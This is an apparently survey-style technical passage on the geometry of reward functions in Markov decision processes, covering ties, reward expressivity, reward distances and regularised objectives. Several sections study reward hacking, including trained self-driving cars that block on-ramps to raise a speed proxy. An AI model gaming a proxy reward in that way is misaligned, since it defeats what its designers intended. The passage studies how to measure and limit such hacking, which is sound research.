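A bonus ε > 0 for going from x, however small, changes g to (ε, −1) and breaks the tie, leaving go-stay as the only optimal policy. A penalty of the same size changes g to (−ε, −1) and leaves only stay-stay optimal.

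Rewards with a tie for first place are rare in the sense that they have measure zero, so a reward drawn at random from a continuous distribution has such a tie with probability zero. Each extra optimal action requires one more slack to be zero, which adds an equation that the reward must satisfy. In the plane of g, these rewards form four rays and the origin, which have no area.

People design rewards rather than drawing them at random, and their designs can produce ties. A reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else creates a tie whenever there are two equally short routes. If two actions always have the same effect, no reward that depends only on the state can make one better than the other.

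Near a tie, a tiny change in the reward can make a very different policy optimal, but the old policy remains nearly optimal. When g = (ε, −1), stay-stay falls short of the optimum by only ε/2. In general, if no entry of the reward changes by more than ε, a policy that was optimal before the change falls short of the new optimum by at most 2ε/(1−γ).

### Rewards that change over time

Hidajat (2026), in *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces*, studies a learner whose losses, or negative rewards, change between episodes while the dynamics stay fixed. If the learner already acts optimally and the losses stay inside one normal cone, its policy remains optimal however much the losses change.

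When the losses move to another cone, a learner that stays on the old optimal face has a shortfall with two parts. The first is the smallest shortfall, under the new losses, of any point on that face. The second is a selection error, the extra shortfall if the learner has chosen a worse point on the face. If the old face is a single corner, there is no selection error, so this part arises only from ties.

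Suppose the old reward is (0, 0, 0, −1) and the new one is R0 plus a bonus of 4 for going from x. The best policy is now go-go, with a return of 4. The best policy on the old face is go-stay, with a return of 3.5, so restricting the choice to that face loses 0.5. A learner that had settled on stay-stay gets 1, so its selection error is 2.5 and its total shortfall is 3. If the new reward were R0 itself, go-stay would be optimal and the restriction would lose nothing, but this learner would still lose 0.5.

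A policy's shortfall is its total discounted slack, so, as Hidajat points out, we can compute it without listing the cones. In the example, staying in y has a slack of 1/3 under the new reward. Go-stay takes that action a discounted total of 1.5 times, so its shortfall is 0.5.

The effect of a mistake also depends on when it occurs. For any horizon of H steps, Hidajat constructs two processes in which a single loss changes by the same amount but the effects differ by a factor of H − 1. In the process with the smaller effect, the change affects one step, while in the other it redirects the rest of the episode.

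### States that an optimal policy never visits

Suppose the two-state process always starts in x. Staying in x gives a reward of 1, staying in y gives c, and going to the other state gives 0. An agent that stays in x forever gets a return of 2, and one that goes to y and stays there gets 1/2 · 2c = c. The same policies therefore maximise J for every c below 2, namely those that stay in x, whatever they would do in y.

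The best action from y still depends on c. Staying at y forever is worth 2c, while going to x and staying there is worth 1/2 · 2 = 1, so going to x is better if c is below 1/2 and staying at y is better if c is above 1/2.

The same policies thus maximise J under the rewards with c = 0 and c = 1, but the optimal actions in y differ. The theorem with Ψ distinguishes these rewards because it requires the zero-slack actions to match in every state. Skalse and colleagues define optimality by J, but their theorem about the set of all optimal policies requires optimality from every state whenever optimal policies leave some states unvisited.

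The extra freedom appears in the polytope as a larger normal cone. When the process starts only in x, stay-stay and stay-go share a corner, whose normal cone is the union of their two cones in the kite. The reward here has g = (c − 2, 1 − 2c). As c rises past 1/2, g moves from the cone for stay-go to the cone for stay-stay. This crosses a boundary in the kite, but when the process starts only in x, both sides are in the same cone.

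Skalse and colleagues also prove a general version for an observer who sees only the trajectories of an agent that uses every optimal action. In the recipe for building rewards, the zero-slack actions must stay the same in the states the agent visits, while any non-empty set of actions may have zero slack in every other state.

This leaves the rewards in unvisited states almost free, but a valuable enough unvisited state could be worth visiting. If c = 100, for example, y is worth 200, or 100 after discounting by one step. Staying in x is worth only 2, so it remains the better choice only if the reward for moving from x to y is below −98.

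The freedom is harmless as long as the agent never reaches the other states. Suppose the true c is 1 but a learner infers c = 0. If the agent ends up in y by accident, it returns to x. Returning is worth 1, while staying in y would have been worth 2.

### Which sets of policies can be optimal

A task may allow more than one policy. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current transition and not on earlier history. They consider three kinds of task:

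- a set of acceptable deterministic policies;
- a partial order on deterministic policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a partial order on trajectories of a fixed length.

They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

The main criterion for a set of acceptable policies is that the reward makes all of them optimal and no other deterministic policy optimal. If every state has a positive start probability, some reward meets this criterion exactly when the set consists of all the corners of some face. Each face corresponds to a list of permitted actions, so the acceptable policies must be exactly those that choose a permitted action in each state, in any combination.

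In the two-state example, 9 of the 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies meet this condition. The other six are the four sets of three policies and the two pairs of opposite corners. For instance, no reward makes stay-stay and go-go the only optimal deterministic policies. If both are optimal, both actions have zero slack in both states, so stay-go and go-stay are optimal too.

With 10 states and 4 actions, the number of sets that meet the condition has 12 digits, while the total number of sets has more than 300,000 digits. A simple task that fails the condition is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. A reward that makes all four of these policies optimal makes every direction optimal in every square, so an agent that changes direction from square to square is also optimal.

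The contradiction also appears for trajectories. Suppose an agent chooses a or b in one state and then a or b in a second state. Write G(a, b) for the return from choosing a and then b. Every Markov reward on states and actions satisfies

G(a, b) + G(b, a) = G(a, a) + G(b, b)

because both sides add up the same four discounted rewards. So no such reward can rank both trajectories with different actions above both trajectories with equal actions.

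Abel and colleagues give another example that depends on an unvisited state. If the two-state process always starts in x, no reward can give stay-stay a higher expected return than stay-go, because the two policies have the same occupancy measure. Judging policies by their expected return from every state would remove this obstacle, but it wouldn't help with the opposite corners.

A looser criterion requires only that every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable deterministic policy. Suppose all policies except go-go are acceptable. These three can't all be optimal unless go-go is too. But a reward of −1 for each go gives stay-stay a return of 0, stay-go and go-stay −0.5 each, and go-go −2. Under this criterion, 13 of the 15 sets in the two-state example are possible, all except the two pairs of opposite corners.

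### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It computes the occupancy measures of the relevant policies and treats the reward as unknown. Each comparison between two policies is then a linear inequality in the reward, so a linear program can check whether any reward satisfies them all.

For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm doesn't need to compare them with every other policy. It is enough to compare them with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. From any unacceptable policy, a series of single-state changes leads to an optimal policy without lowering the return. If the acceptable policies beat all their neighbours, the series must end at an acceptable policy, and it has to pass through a neighbour on the way. The original policy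 is therefore no better than that neighbour. (The proof limits the number of neighbours to |A| for each acceptable policy. The correct limit is |S|(|A| − 1), which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

The running time is polynomial, but the size of the input includes the list of policies, which can itself be very long.

When every state has a positive start probability, the face condition gives a simpler test for exact optimality. The test counts the different actions that the acceptable policies use in each state and multiplies these counts. A reward that makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal exists if and only if the product equals the number of acceptable policies. Stay-stay and go-go fail the test because the product is 2 · 2 = 4 but there are only two policies. When the test succeeds, one such reward assigns 0 to the actions that the acceptable policies use in each state and −1 to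 all others.

The linear program may need to choose from infinitely many reward values. Abel and colleagues prove that if the reward for each next state must be 0 or 1, deciding whether any such reward satisfies a given list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. They also show that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even if no single reward expresses it in all of them.

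In an experiment, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small process, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express, and the expressible share fell as the policies in a set became less alike. The face condition explains this. A process with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, which form 3,240 pairs. If every state can be the start, only the 324 pairs whose policies differ in a single state can be the only optimal deterministic policies for some reward.

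### Which preferences a reward can represent

Abel and colleagues present their results as a test of the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising expected cumulative reward can capture everything we mean by goals. They leave open which axioms about preferences separate expressible from inexpressible tasks. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) addresses this question and also allows policies that depend on history. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), the 2022 paper finds that a Markov reward can represent preferences exactly when they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern utility axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference, which concerns discounting.

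Independence, one of the four, implies that if two options are each better than both of two others, any lottery over the first pair is better than any lottery over the second. Preferring both stay-stay and go-go to the other two policies breaks this rule. Because the kite's diagonals cross, choosing stay-stay with probability 3/4 and go-go with probability 1/4 gives the same expected visits as a fair coin toss between stay-go and go-stay, yet the rule requires the first lottery to be better.

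### Using several rewards

A designer can avoid some of these limits by using more than one reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, sets a minimum return for each reward and accepts a policy if it meets every minimum. Two rewards are enough to accept only stay-stay and go-go among the deterministic policies. The first reward gives 1 for going from x and −1 for going from y, the second is its negative, and both minimums are −1/4. Stay-stay and go-go return 0 under both rewards, while each of the other deterministic policies returns −1/2 under one of them.

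Miura proves that a single reward with a minimum is enough exactly when the smallest convex region containing the acceptable policies doesn't meet the corresponding region for the unacceptable ones. In the example, these regions are the kite's two diagonals, which cross, so one reward isn't enough. With enough rewards, each with its own minimum, any set of deterministic policies can be separated from the other deterministic policies, provided no unacceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an acceptable one. Each unacceptable policy is a corner, so one minimum can cut it off without excluding any acceptable policy. But the minimums also admit policies that randomise. In the two-state example, an agent that tosses a coin at every step meets both minimums, although it often chooses different actions in the two states.

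Another approach is to accept every efficient policy, meaning one for which no other policy does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. Suppose one reward pays 1 for staying in x and the other pays 1 for staying in y. The efficient policies are then the points on the two sides of the kite that meet at stay-stay. Three of them are deterministic (stay-stay, stay-go and go-stay), and no single reward makes exactly those three optimal. The midpoint between stay-go and go-stay is not efficient, because its return is 0.75 under each reward, while stay-stay's is 1 under each.

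Mifrani and Noll note that efficient points always form a connected union of faces. Any such union that contains both the stay-stay and go-go corners also contains a third corner, so these two can't be the only efficient corners.

Lexicographic rewards are ranked by priority, and lower-priority rewards only break ties. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study when preferences require such rewards. They drop von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which rules out goals so important that no gain elsewhere can make up for even a tiny loss in them.

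Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no single reward reproduces the lexicographic order of all policies if at least two of the rewards each distinguish between some policies and are neither equivalent nor opposite to each other. But a single reward can reproduce the set of optimal policies, because the occupancy measures that maximize the first reward form a face of the polytope, and those among them that maximize the second form a face of that face, which is also a face of the polytope. For example, if the first reward is (0, 0, 0, −1) and the second is R0, only go-stay is optimal. It is also the only optimal policy for the single reward obtained by adding a small enough positive multiple of R0 to the first reward.

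### Adding memory

A reward that depends on history can also express tasks that a Markov reward can't. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) study such rewards in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, a follow-up to the 2021 paper. If a finite memory can hold the relevant history, adding that memory to the state makes the reward Markov. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves for its own class of history-dependent rewards that at least one optimal policy depends only on this extended state.

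In the two-state example, suppose the agent remembers its first action and earns 1 each time it repeats that action. Stay-stay and go-go always repeat it, so each returns 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. Stay-go repeats it only when starting in x, and go-stay only when starting in y, so each returns 1/2 on average. The reward now ranks stay-stay and go-go, which are opposite corners, above the other two policies.

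The extended process has six states, because the memory can be empty, "stay" or "go" in both x and y. The face condition still applies. An agent that stays for ever if it starts in x and goes for ever if it starts in y also earns the maximum, because its first choice in x is independent of its first choice in y. A longer memory lets rewards express more tasks, but Abel and colleagues warn in the 2021 paper that general history-based rewards may be impractical to learn, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

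## Angles between rewards and the cost of optimising the wrong one

A designer rarely knows exactly the right reward, so the agent usually optimises a proxy, a stand-in for the true reward, and may lose true return. Checking whether two rewards have the same policy order, or the same optimal policies, gives only a yes-or-no answer. To estimate the loss, we need a distance between rewards.

The straight-line distance between reward vectors doesn't measure how differently they rank policies, since positive scaling can make it as large as we like without changing the ranking. Shaping R0 with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 4 likewise moves it a distance of 4.9 without changing any comparison between policies.

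### The STARC distance

In *STARC*, short for standardised reward comparison, Skalse and colleagues remove the harmless differences before they measure anything:

1. Replace each reward with its canonical form, which removes shaping and successor redistribution.
2. Divide each nonzero canonical form by its length, which removes positive scaling.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

Each step allows some choice, so STARC is a family of distances. Skalse and Abate's standard version uses the shortest canonical form and half the straight-line distance, which gives a number from 0 to 1. If the canonical forms meet at an angle θ, this number is sin(θ/2). The errors of 0.5 or 1 in their theorems about wrong discounts and wrong dynamics are on the same scale.

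The shortest canonical form of R0 is (−0.2, −0.1, 0.7, −0.4), with length 0.84. R1 is R0 with a bonus of 2 for going from x to y, and its shortest canonical form is (−1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), with length 1.22. Their dot product is 0.5, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5/(0.84 · 1.22) ≈ 0.49. The angle is about 61° and the distance is 0.51.

### Bounding regret from both sides

Regret is the true return that an agent loses by following one policy instead of another. Let J be the return under the true reward R, J' the return under the proxy R', and range(J) the difference between the highest and lowest values of J.

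A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever J'(π₂) ≥ J'(π₁),

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · range(J) · d(R, R')

So if the proxy rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁, switching to π₂ can't cost much when the distance is small.

A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies satisfies J'(π₂) ≥ J'(π₁) and

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L · range(J) · d(R, R')

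Completeness also requires the distance between any two rewards to be zero if all policies are equally good under each. U and L may depend on the environment but not on the rewards.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and the occupancy polytope shows why. Let P and P' be the projections of R and R' onto the directions parallel to the polytope, and suppose the angle θ between them is at most 90°.

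- **Upper bound.** A switch from π₁ to π₂ moves the occupancy measure by some vector v. If the proxy doesn't object, v makes an angle of at most 90° with P', and so at most 90° + θ with P. The loss is therefore at most |v| · |P| · sin θ. The length of v can't exceed the polytope's diameter, and range(J) is at least |P| times the polytope's smallest width.
- **Lower bound.** The polytope contains a small ball, and inside the ball we can move in any direction. Moving perpendicular to P', on the side that points away from P, leaves the proxy return unchanged and loses |P| · sin θ per unit of distance. Range(J) is at most |P| times the diameter.

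The worst regret, as a share of range(J), therefore lies between two fixed multiples of sin θ. For angles above 90°, the same argument works with 1 in place of sin θ. Any other sound and complete distance differs from STARC only by constant factors.

In the two-state example, take R0 as the true reward and R1 as the proxy. Consider a policy that tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or go at each visit to x, and always stays in y. Its return is 4/3 under R0 and 2 under R1. Go-go returns 0 under R0 and 2 under R1. Switching to go-go therefore leaves the proxy return unchanged but lowers the true return by 4/3, which is 89% of the range. No other switch that leaves the proxy return unchanged lowers the true return by more.

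### Rewards that never conflict

Completeness implies that a proxy at any positive distance from the true reward can mislead. Skalse and colleagues had already proved a version of this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. They proved that if two rewards are not hackable over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, either both order the policies the same way or one gives every policy the same return.

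Suppose that R and R' never conflict and that neither is indifferent among all policies.

1. Among the best policies under R, take one with the highest return under R', and call it H. Any policy that beat H under R' would do worse than H under R, which would be a conflict. So H is best under both rewards. By the same argument, some policy L is worst under both.
2. Let M(λ) be an agent that tosses a weighted coin once at the start, then follows H with probability λ and L otherwise. Its return under each reward rises steadily with λ. Any policy π therefore has the same return as some M(α) under R and some M(β) under R'.
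3. If α is less than β, choose δ between them. Then M(δ) beats π under R and loses to π under R', which is a conflict. The same happens in reverse if α is greater than β.
4. So α = β for every policy, and both rewards rank policies by this one number.

Skalse and colleagues treat memoryless policies separately and give this argument only for agents with memory, because M(λ) has to remember its coin toss. But some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure as M(λ), so the argument covers that case too. Their separate proof is still useful because it needs only a small region of policies, which shows that a designer can't avoid conflicts by considering only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

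Two rewards that conflict over all policies may not conflict over a finite set. Adding a bonus of 1 to R0 for going from x to y gives a reward that never conflicts with R0 over the four deterministic policies, although the bonus changes which of them tie. A conflict appears once the agent can randomise. Stay-stay returns 1 with or without the bonus, while a policy that always goes from x and stays in y one time in seven returns 1.1 with the bonus and only 0.15 without it.

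Skalse and colleagues prove that, on a finite set of policies, any reward has another reward that never conflicts with it but ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. If they do, two rewards that aren't indifferent between the policies must rank them either identically or in reverse order. The same paper studies an agent with the right reward but a wrong model of the dynamics. Conflicts are essentially unavoidable there too on large sets of policies, and even a finite set doesn't guarantee an exception.

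A conflict somewhere in the polytope may not matter in practice. Skalse and colleagues say their own definition is arguably too strict, partly because it counts policies with a high true return and a low proxy return, which an agent optimising the proxy is unlikely to find.

### Similar rewards can have different optima

R0 and R1 are 61° apart, but go-stay is the only optimal policy for both. Giving R0 a bonus of 2.9 or 3.1 produces two rewards that are only 1.8° apart but lie on opposite sides of a cone boundary. Go-stay is optimal with the smaller bonus and go-go with the larger.

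The regret bound still holds, because with a bonus of 2.9 an agent that optimises the wrong one of these two rewards loses only 0.05 (go-stay returns 2.95 and go-go returns 2.9). The change in behaviour still matters if the designer cares about something that neither reward measures.

A proxy's optimum can be good even when the angle is large. For example, an agent that fully optimises R1 loses nothing under R0. The 89% loss occurs only when an agent switches from one suboptimal policy to another because R1 scores the second one higher.

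### Earlier distances: EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first such distance, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. EPIC replaces each reward with

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

where S, S' and A are states and an action drawn independently from fixed distributions. This is potential shaping, with the average reward for leaving a state as its potential, plus a constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two results and takes √((1−ρ)/2) as the distance.

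The formula doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the same distance can be used for many environments. But this also means that EPIC doesn't account for successor redistribution, so it counts rewards for transitions that can't happen. Suppose we add a million to R0 for an impossible transition, choosing to go in state x and ending up still in x. Every return stays the same, but with uniform distributions the EPIC distance between the original and modified rewards is more than 0.7. If we add the million to both R0 and −R0, the EPIC distance between them is almost zero, although they rank policies in opposite orders.

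EPIC has a regret bound, but Skalse and colleagues point out that the bound is proportional to the size of the reward vector, which can be very large even when the range of returns is very small. By their definitions, EPIC is neither sound nor complete.

DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), which Wulfe and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the transition probabilities when it removes shaping. But one term of its formula pairs a possible successor of s with a possible successor of s', and the environment may not allow a move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states in a fixed cycle and two rewards that are zero on every possible transition, yet the DARD distance between them is positive. When Skalse and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD.

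### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of measuring the distance between rewards on random processes with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards, they computed how closely each measure correlated with the regret from optimising one reward instead of the other.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
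| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, subtracting the values of a random policy | 0.856 |
| the same, with absolute differences instead of squared ones | 0.873 |

Using STARC's canonical form instead of EPIC's improved the correlation in 40 of 42 otherwise identical comparisons. The choice of norm also mattered, and one combination of EPIC's canonical form with a different norm lowered the correlation to 0.052. This experiment measured regret only between optimal policies, so it tests a narrower claim than the theorems, which cover every pair.

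In large environments, distances have to be estimated from samples, which introduces errors. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that exact EPIC needs every transition, which restricts it to small environments. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance from samples for a simulated robot arm, on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 instead of 0 for a shaped copy, and 1.71 instead of 2 for the reversed reward. The rewards were ranked correctly, but the estimates were too inaccurate to use in a regret bound.

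The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances for evaluating learned rewards when the true reward is available. But a benchmark's reward may not be the true one. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), nine trained policies earned over 75% of the benchmark's reward for tasks such as walking and crawling, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts, one hopping backwards and one rocking in place, earned about as much. A learned reward at distance zero from that benchmark reward would share this fault.

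### When more optimisation makes things worse

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in Markov decision processes. They optimised a proxy with increasing pressure, from a nearly random policy up to the proxy's optimum, and recorded the true return along the way.

Their environments were grids of up to 14 × 14 squares, grids with a cliff, random processes with up to 512 states, and trees up to nine levels deep. Discounts ranged from 0.5 to 0.99. In each environment they drew two random rewards, took one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. In 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting cases, the true return rose and then fell.

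That percentage depends heavily on how the experimenters drew the rewards. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, and people don't write rewards at random. Blending also produces smaller angles, but the experimenters chose the mix of angles. The result shows that the effect is common across many kinds of environment, but not how often a carefully designed proxy would fail.

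Their geometric explanation doesn't depend on the sampling. Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, this direction is the projected proxy, so the true return rises as long as the angle between the rewards is below 90°. When training reaches a side of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true return.

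For example, in the kite, let R0 be the true reward and start with a policy that tosses a coin in each state. Its true return is 0.5.

- With a bonus of 4 in the proxy, the angle is 80°. The path first reaches the side where the agent never stays in x, at a true return of 0.58. It then follows that side to go-go, where the true return is 0.
- With a bonus of 2, the angle is 61°. The path reaches the same side at a true return of 0.75, then turns the other way and ends at go-stay, with a true return of 1.5.

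The change happens at a bonus of 3, or an angle of 73°, where the proxy's optimum jumps from one corner to the other. Karwowski and colleagues show the same kind of jump in their own two-state process. It is uncertain how closely this describes training a large neural network, because training adjusts the network's weights and need not follow the steepest path through the polytope.

### Stopping early

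Suppose a designer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. If a training step makes an angle α with the proxy and α + θ exceeds 90°, then some reward within θ of the proxy falls during that step. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop before the first step for which

[J'(πᵢ₊₁) − J'(πᵢ)] / |ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ| < sin θ · |P'|

The left-hand side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance moved in the polytope, and it equals |P'| cos α. It never increases along the steepest path, so later steps are never safer than earlier ones.

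The rule prevented every fall in true return in the experiments, but it also gave up a lot of true reward, on average between 10% in random processes and 44% in the cliff grids. In the kite example, given the correct angle, the rule stops both of the paths above when they reach the side. With a bonus of 4, stopping there keeps a return of 0.58 that the agent would otherwise lose, but with a bonus of 2 it leaves the return at 0.75 when continuing would have raised it to 1.5. This happens because the rule stops to prevent a fall in return under any reward within the angle, even though the return under most of those rewards would have continued to rise. If the designer's bound on the angle is too small, the guarantee does not hold.

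The preprint measures the angle incorrectly. It projects rewards onto the span of the polytope, the smallest linear space that contains it, and claims that the angle is zero exactly when two rewards have the same policy order. But the polytope does not contain the origin, so its span has one more dimension than the space of directions parallel to it, and adding a constant to every reward moves the projection along that extra dimension. R0 and R0 + 1 have the same policy order, but their projections onto the span are 41° apart. With a bound of 20°, the stopping rule would halt training on R0 + 1 before the first step but let training on R0 begin. Projecting onto the parallel directions, as Skalse and Abate do, makes the angle zero, so the rule treats both rewards the same.

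### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A bound on the angle assumes that the proxy is roughly right everywhere, but many proxies are accurate for ordinary behaviour and badly wrong outside it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of all vehicles. With ordinary drivers, higher speed goes with shorter journeys. But the trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely, and the drivers stuck on the ramps never arrived.

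They therefore require only that the proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the state-action pairs that some base policy visits. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy. To limit it, they penalise the difference between occupancy measures. Let b and p be the occupancy measures of the base policy and the new policy, scaled to sum to 1. The chi-squared divergence between them is

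χ² = Σ (p − b)² / b, summed over all state-action pairs

It grows quickly when the new policy often visits pairs that are rare under the base policy. If the new policy visits no pair that the base policy never visits, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √(1−r²) · √χ²]

Each gain is the improvement in average reward per step over the base policy, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The bound follows from rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1−r²) times an error that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Moving from b to p raises the average error by at most √χ², so the error term adds at most √((1−r²)χ²) to the proxy gain. Subtracting this amount from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the bound.

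Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, which discourages changes in the action probabilities in each state. Over many steps, small changes in those probabilities can lead to very different states. In a simulation of insulin dosing, giving only slightly less insulin at each step eventually pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in several environments. The table gives median true returns over five runs, and higher is better:

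| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on action probabilities (KL) | Penalty on occupancy (χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| small grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The usual penalty measures change in action probabilities with KL divergence. The occupancy penalty did better in all four environments, and by a wide margin in insulin dosing, where the usual penalty failed to improve on the base policy. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, and a designer who can't measure the true return would have to choose the strength in some other way. In a fifth test, on a language model that gives single responses, the action-probability and occupancy penalties are the same. Replacing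 KL with χ² in that test raised the median true reward from 16.81 to 16.94, compared with 16.37 for the base policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound by splitting the true reward instead of the proxy. The true reward is r times the proxy plus an error that is uncorrelated with the proxy, which gives

true gain ≥ r · proxy gain − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

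This bound is never weaker, because it doesn't penalise the part of the shift in occupancy that already shows up as proxy gain. Policies trained on it had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in all the environments tested.

Correlation over visited pairs is also the cosine of an angle, with each pair weighted by how often the base policy visits it. Unlike the STARC angle, this angle changes when we shape a reward. Suppose the base policy chooses each action with equal probability in both states of the two-state example. R0 and its shaped version (0, 2, −1, −4) rank all policies the same way, but their correlation is −0.07, so the shaped version doesn't count as a proxy for R0. Putting both rewards into canonical form first would raise the correlation to 1.

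## Objectives and settings where reward is not linear on a polytope

The results so far apply to an agent that maximises η · R over the whole occupancy polytope. Some agents also earn a bonus for randomising, some have to stay within a budget, and some can't see which state they are in. In many of these cases the agent maximises

η · R + h(η)

over a feasible set of occupancy measures, where neither the set nor the function h depends on the reward. If a change to R adds the same constant to every policy's return, it also adds that constant to every score, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Potential shaping and successor redistribution are therefore still harmless. Positive scaling is harmless on any feasible set when h is zero, but otherwise it changes how much the reward counts relative to h.

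### Entropy bonuses

The entropy of the agent's choice of action in state s, −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s), measures how random that choice is. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action in s and largest when all actions are equally likely. An entropy-maximising agent maximises its expected return plus α times the discounted entropy of its choices, where α > 0 is the temperature.

Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. Under entropy regularization with temperature α, the optimal policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(reward/α). At α = 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, but doubling the rewards changes them to 0.88 and 0.12, as would halving the temperature.

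With several states, the action values include future entropy:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γV(s')], where V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

The sum runs over actions, and the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Under R0 at temperature 1, the agent goes from x with probability 0.59 and stays in y with probability 0.79. This policy lies inside the kite, at about (0.46, 0.25), and has a return of 0.96.

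If the agent visits every state, the optimum can't lie on the boundary, because raising an action's probability from zero to a small ε adds about −ε log ε to the entropy, which outweighs any loss proportional to ε. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the score is strictly concave in the occupancy measure. The optimum is therefore also unique, since the midpoint of two distinct optima would score higher than either.

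*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that shaping preserves this optimum under any dynamics. If V and Q solve the equations above, then V − Φ and Q − Φ solve them for the shaped reward. Within a state, every exponent falls by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same point. The shaped reward (0, 2, −1, −4) therefore gives probabilities of 0.59 and 0.79, the same as R0, while 2R0 gives 0.70 and 0.95.

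Some objectives penalise departures from a reference policy π₀ by subtracting α log(π/π₀) from the reward at each step. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that shaping preserves optimal policies here too. It also proves that replacing π₀ with π₁ has no effect if we add α log(π₀/π₁) to the reward.

A Boltzmann agent also randomises, but it computes each action's slack as if it would act optimally afterwards. Under R0 with β = 1, it goes from x with probability 0.62 and stays in y with probability 0.82. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the dynamics, discount and temperature are known, entropy-maximising and Boltzmann policies both determine the reward only up to shaping and redistribution.

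*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, in finite processes, the entropy-maximising policy approaches an ordinary optimal policy as the temperature falls to zero. If several policies are optimal, it approaches a particular one of them. Under the reward (0, 0, 0, −1), for example, staying in x and going from x are equally good. In the limit, the agent stays with probability 0.62, because from x it can randomise again later, whereas in y it has only one optimal action. The same paper gives another way to lower the temperature that leads to a different optimal policy.

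Other penalties on certainty may leave the optimum on the boundary. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare entropy with one such penalty, half the sum of the squared probabilities, for one state with two actions worth 0 and 2. Entropy gives the actions probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. The squared penalty gives them 0 and 1, and does so whenever the second action's reward exceeds the first's by at least 1. Shaping still preserves the optimal policy under this penalty, but the optimal policy no longer determines the reward up to shaping.

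### Cost limits

A constrained process adds a cost function and a limit on the expected discounted cost. Cost is linear in η, so the limit cuts the polytope with a flat boundary, and the best point may be a new corner partway along an old edge.

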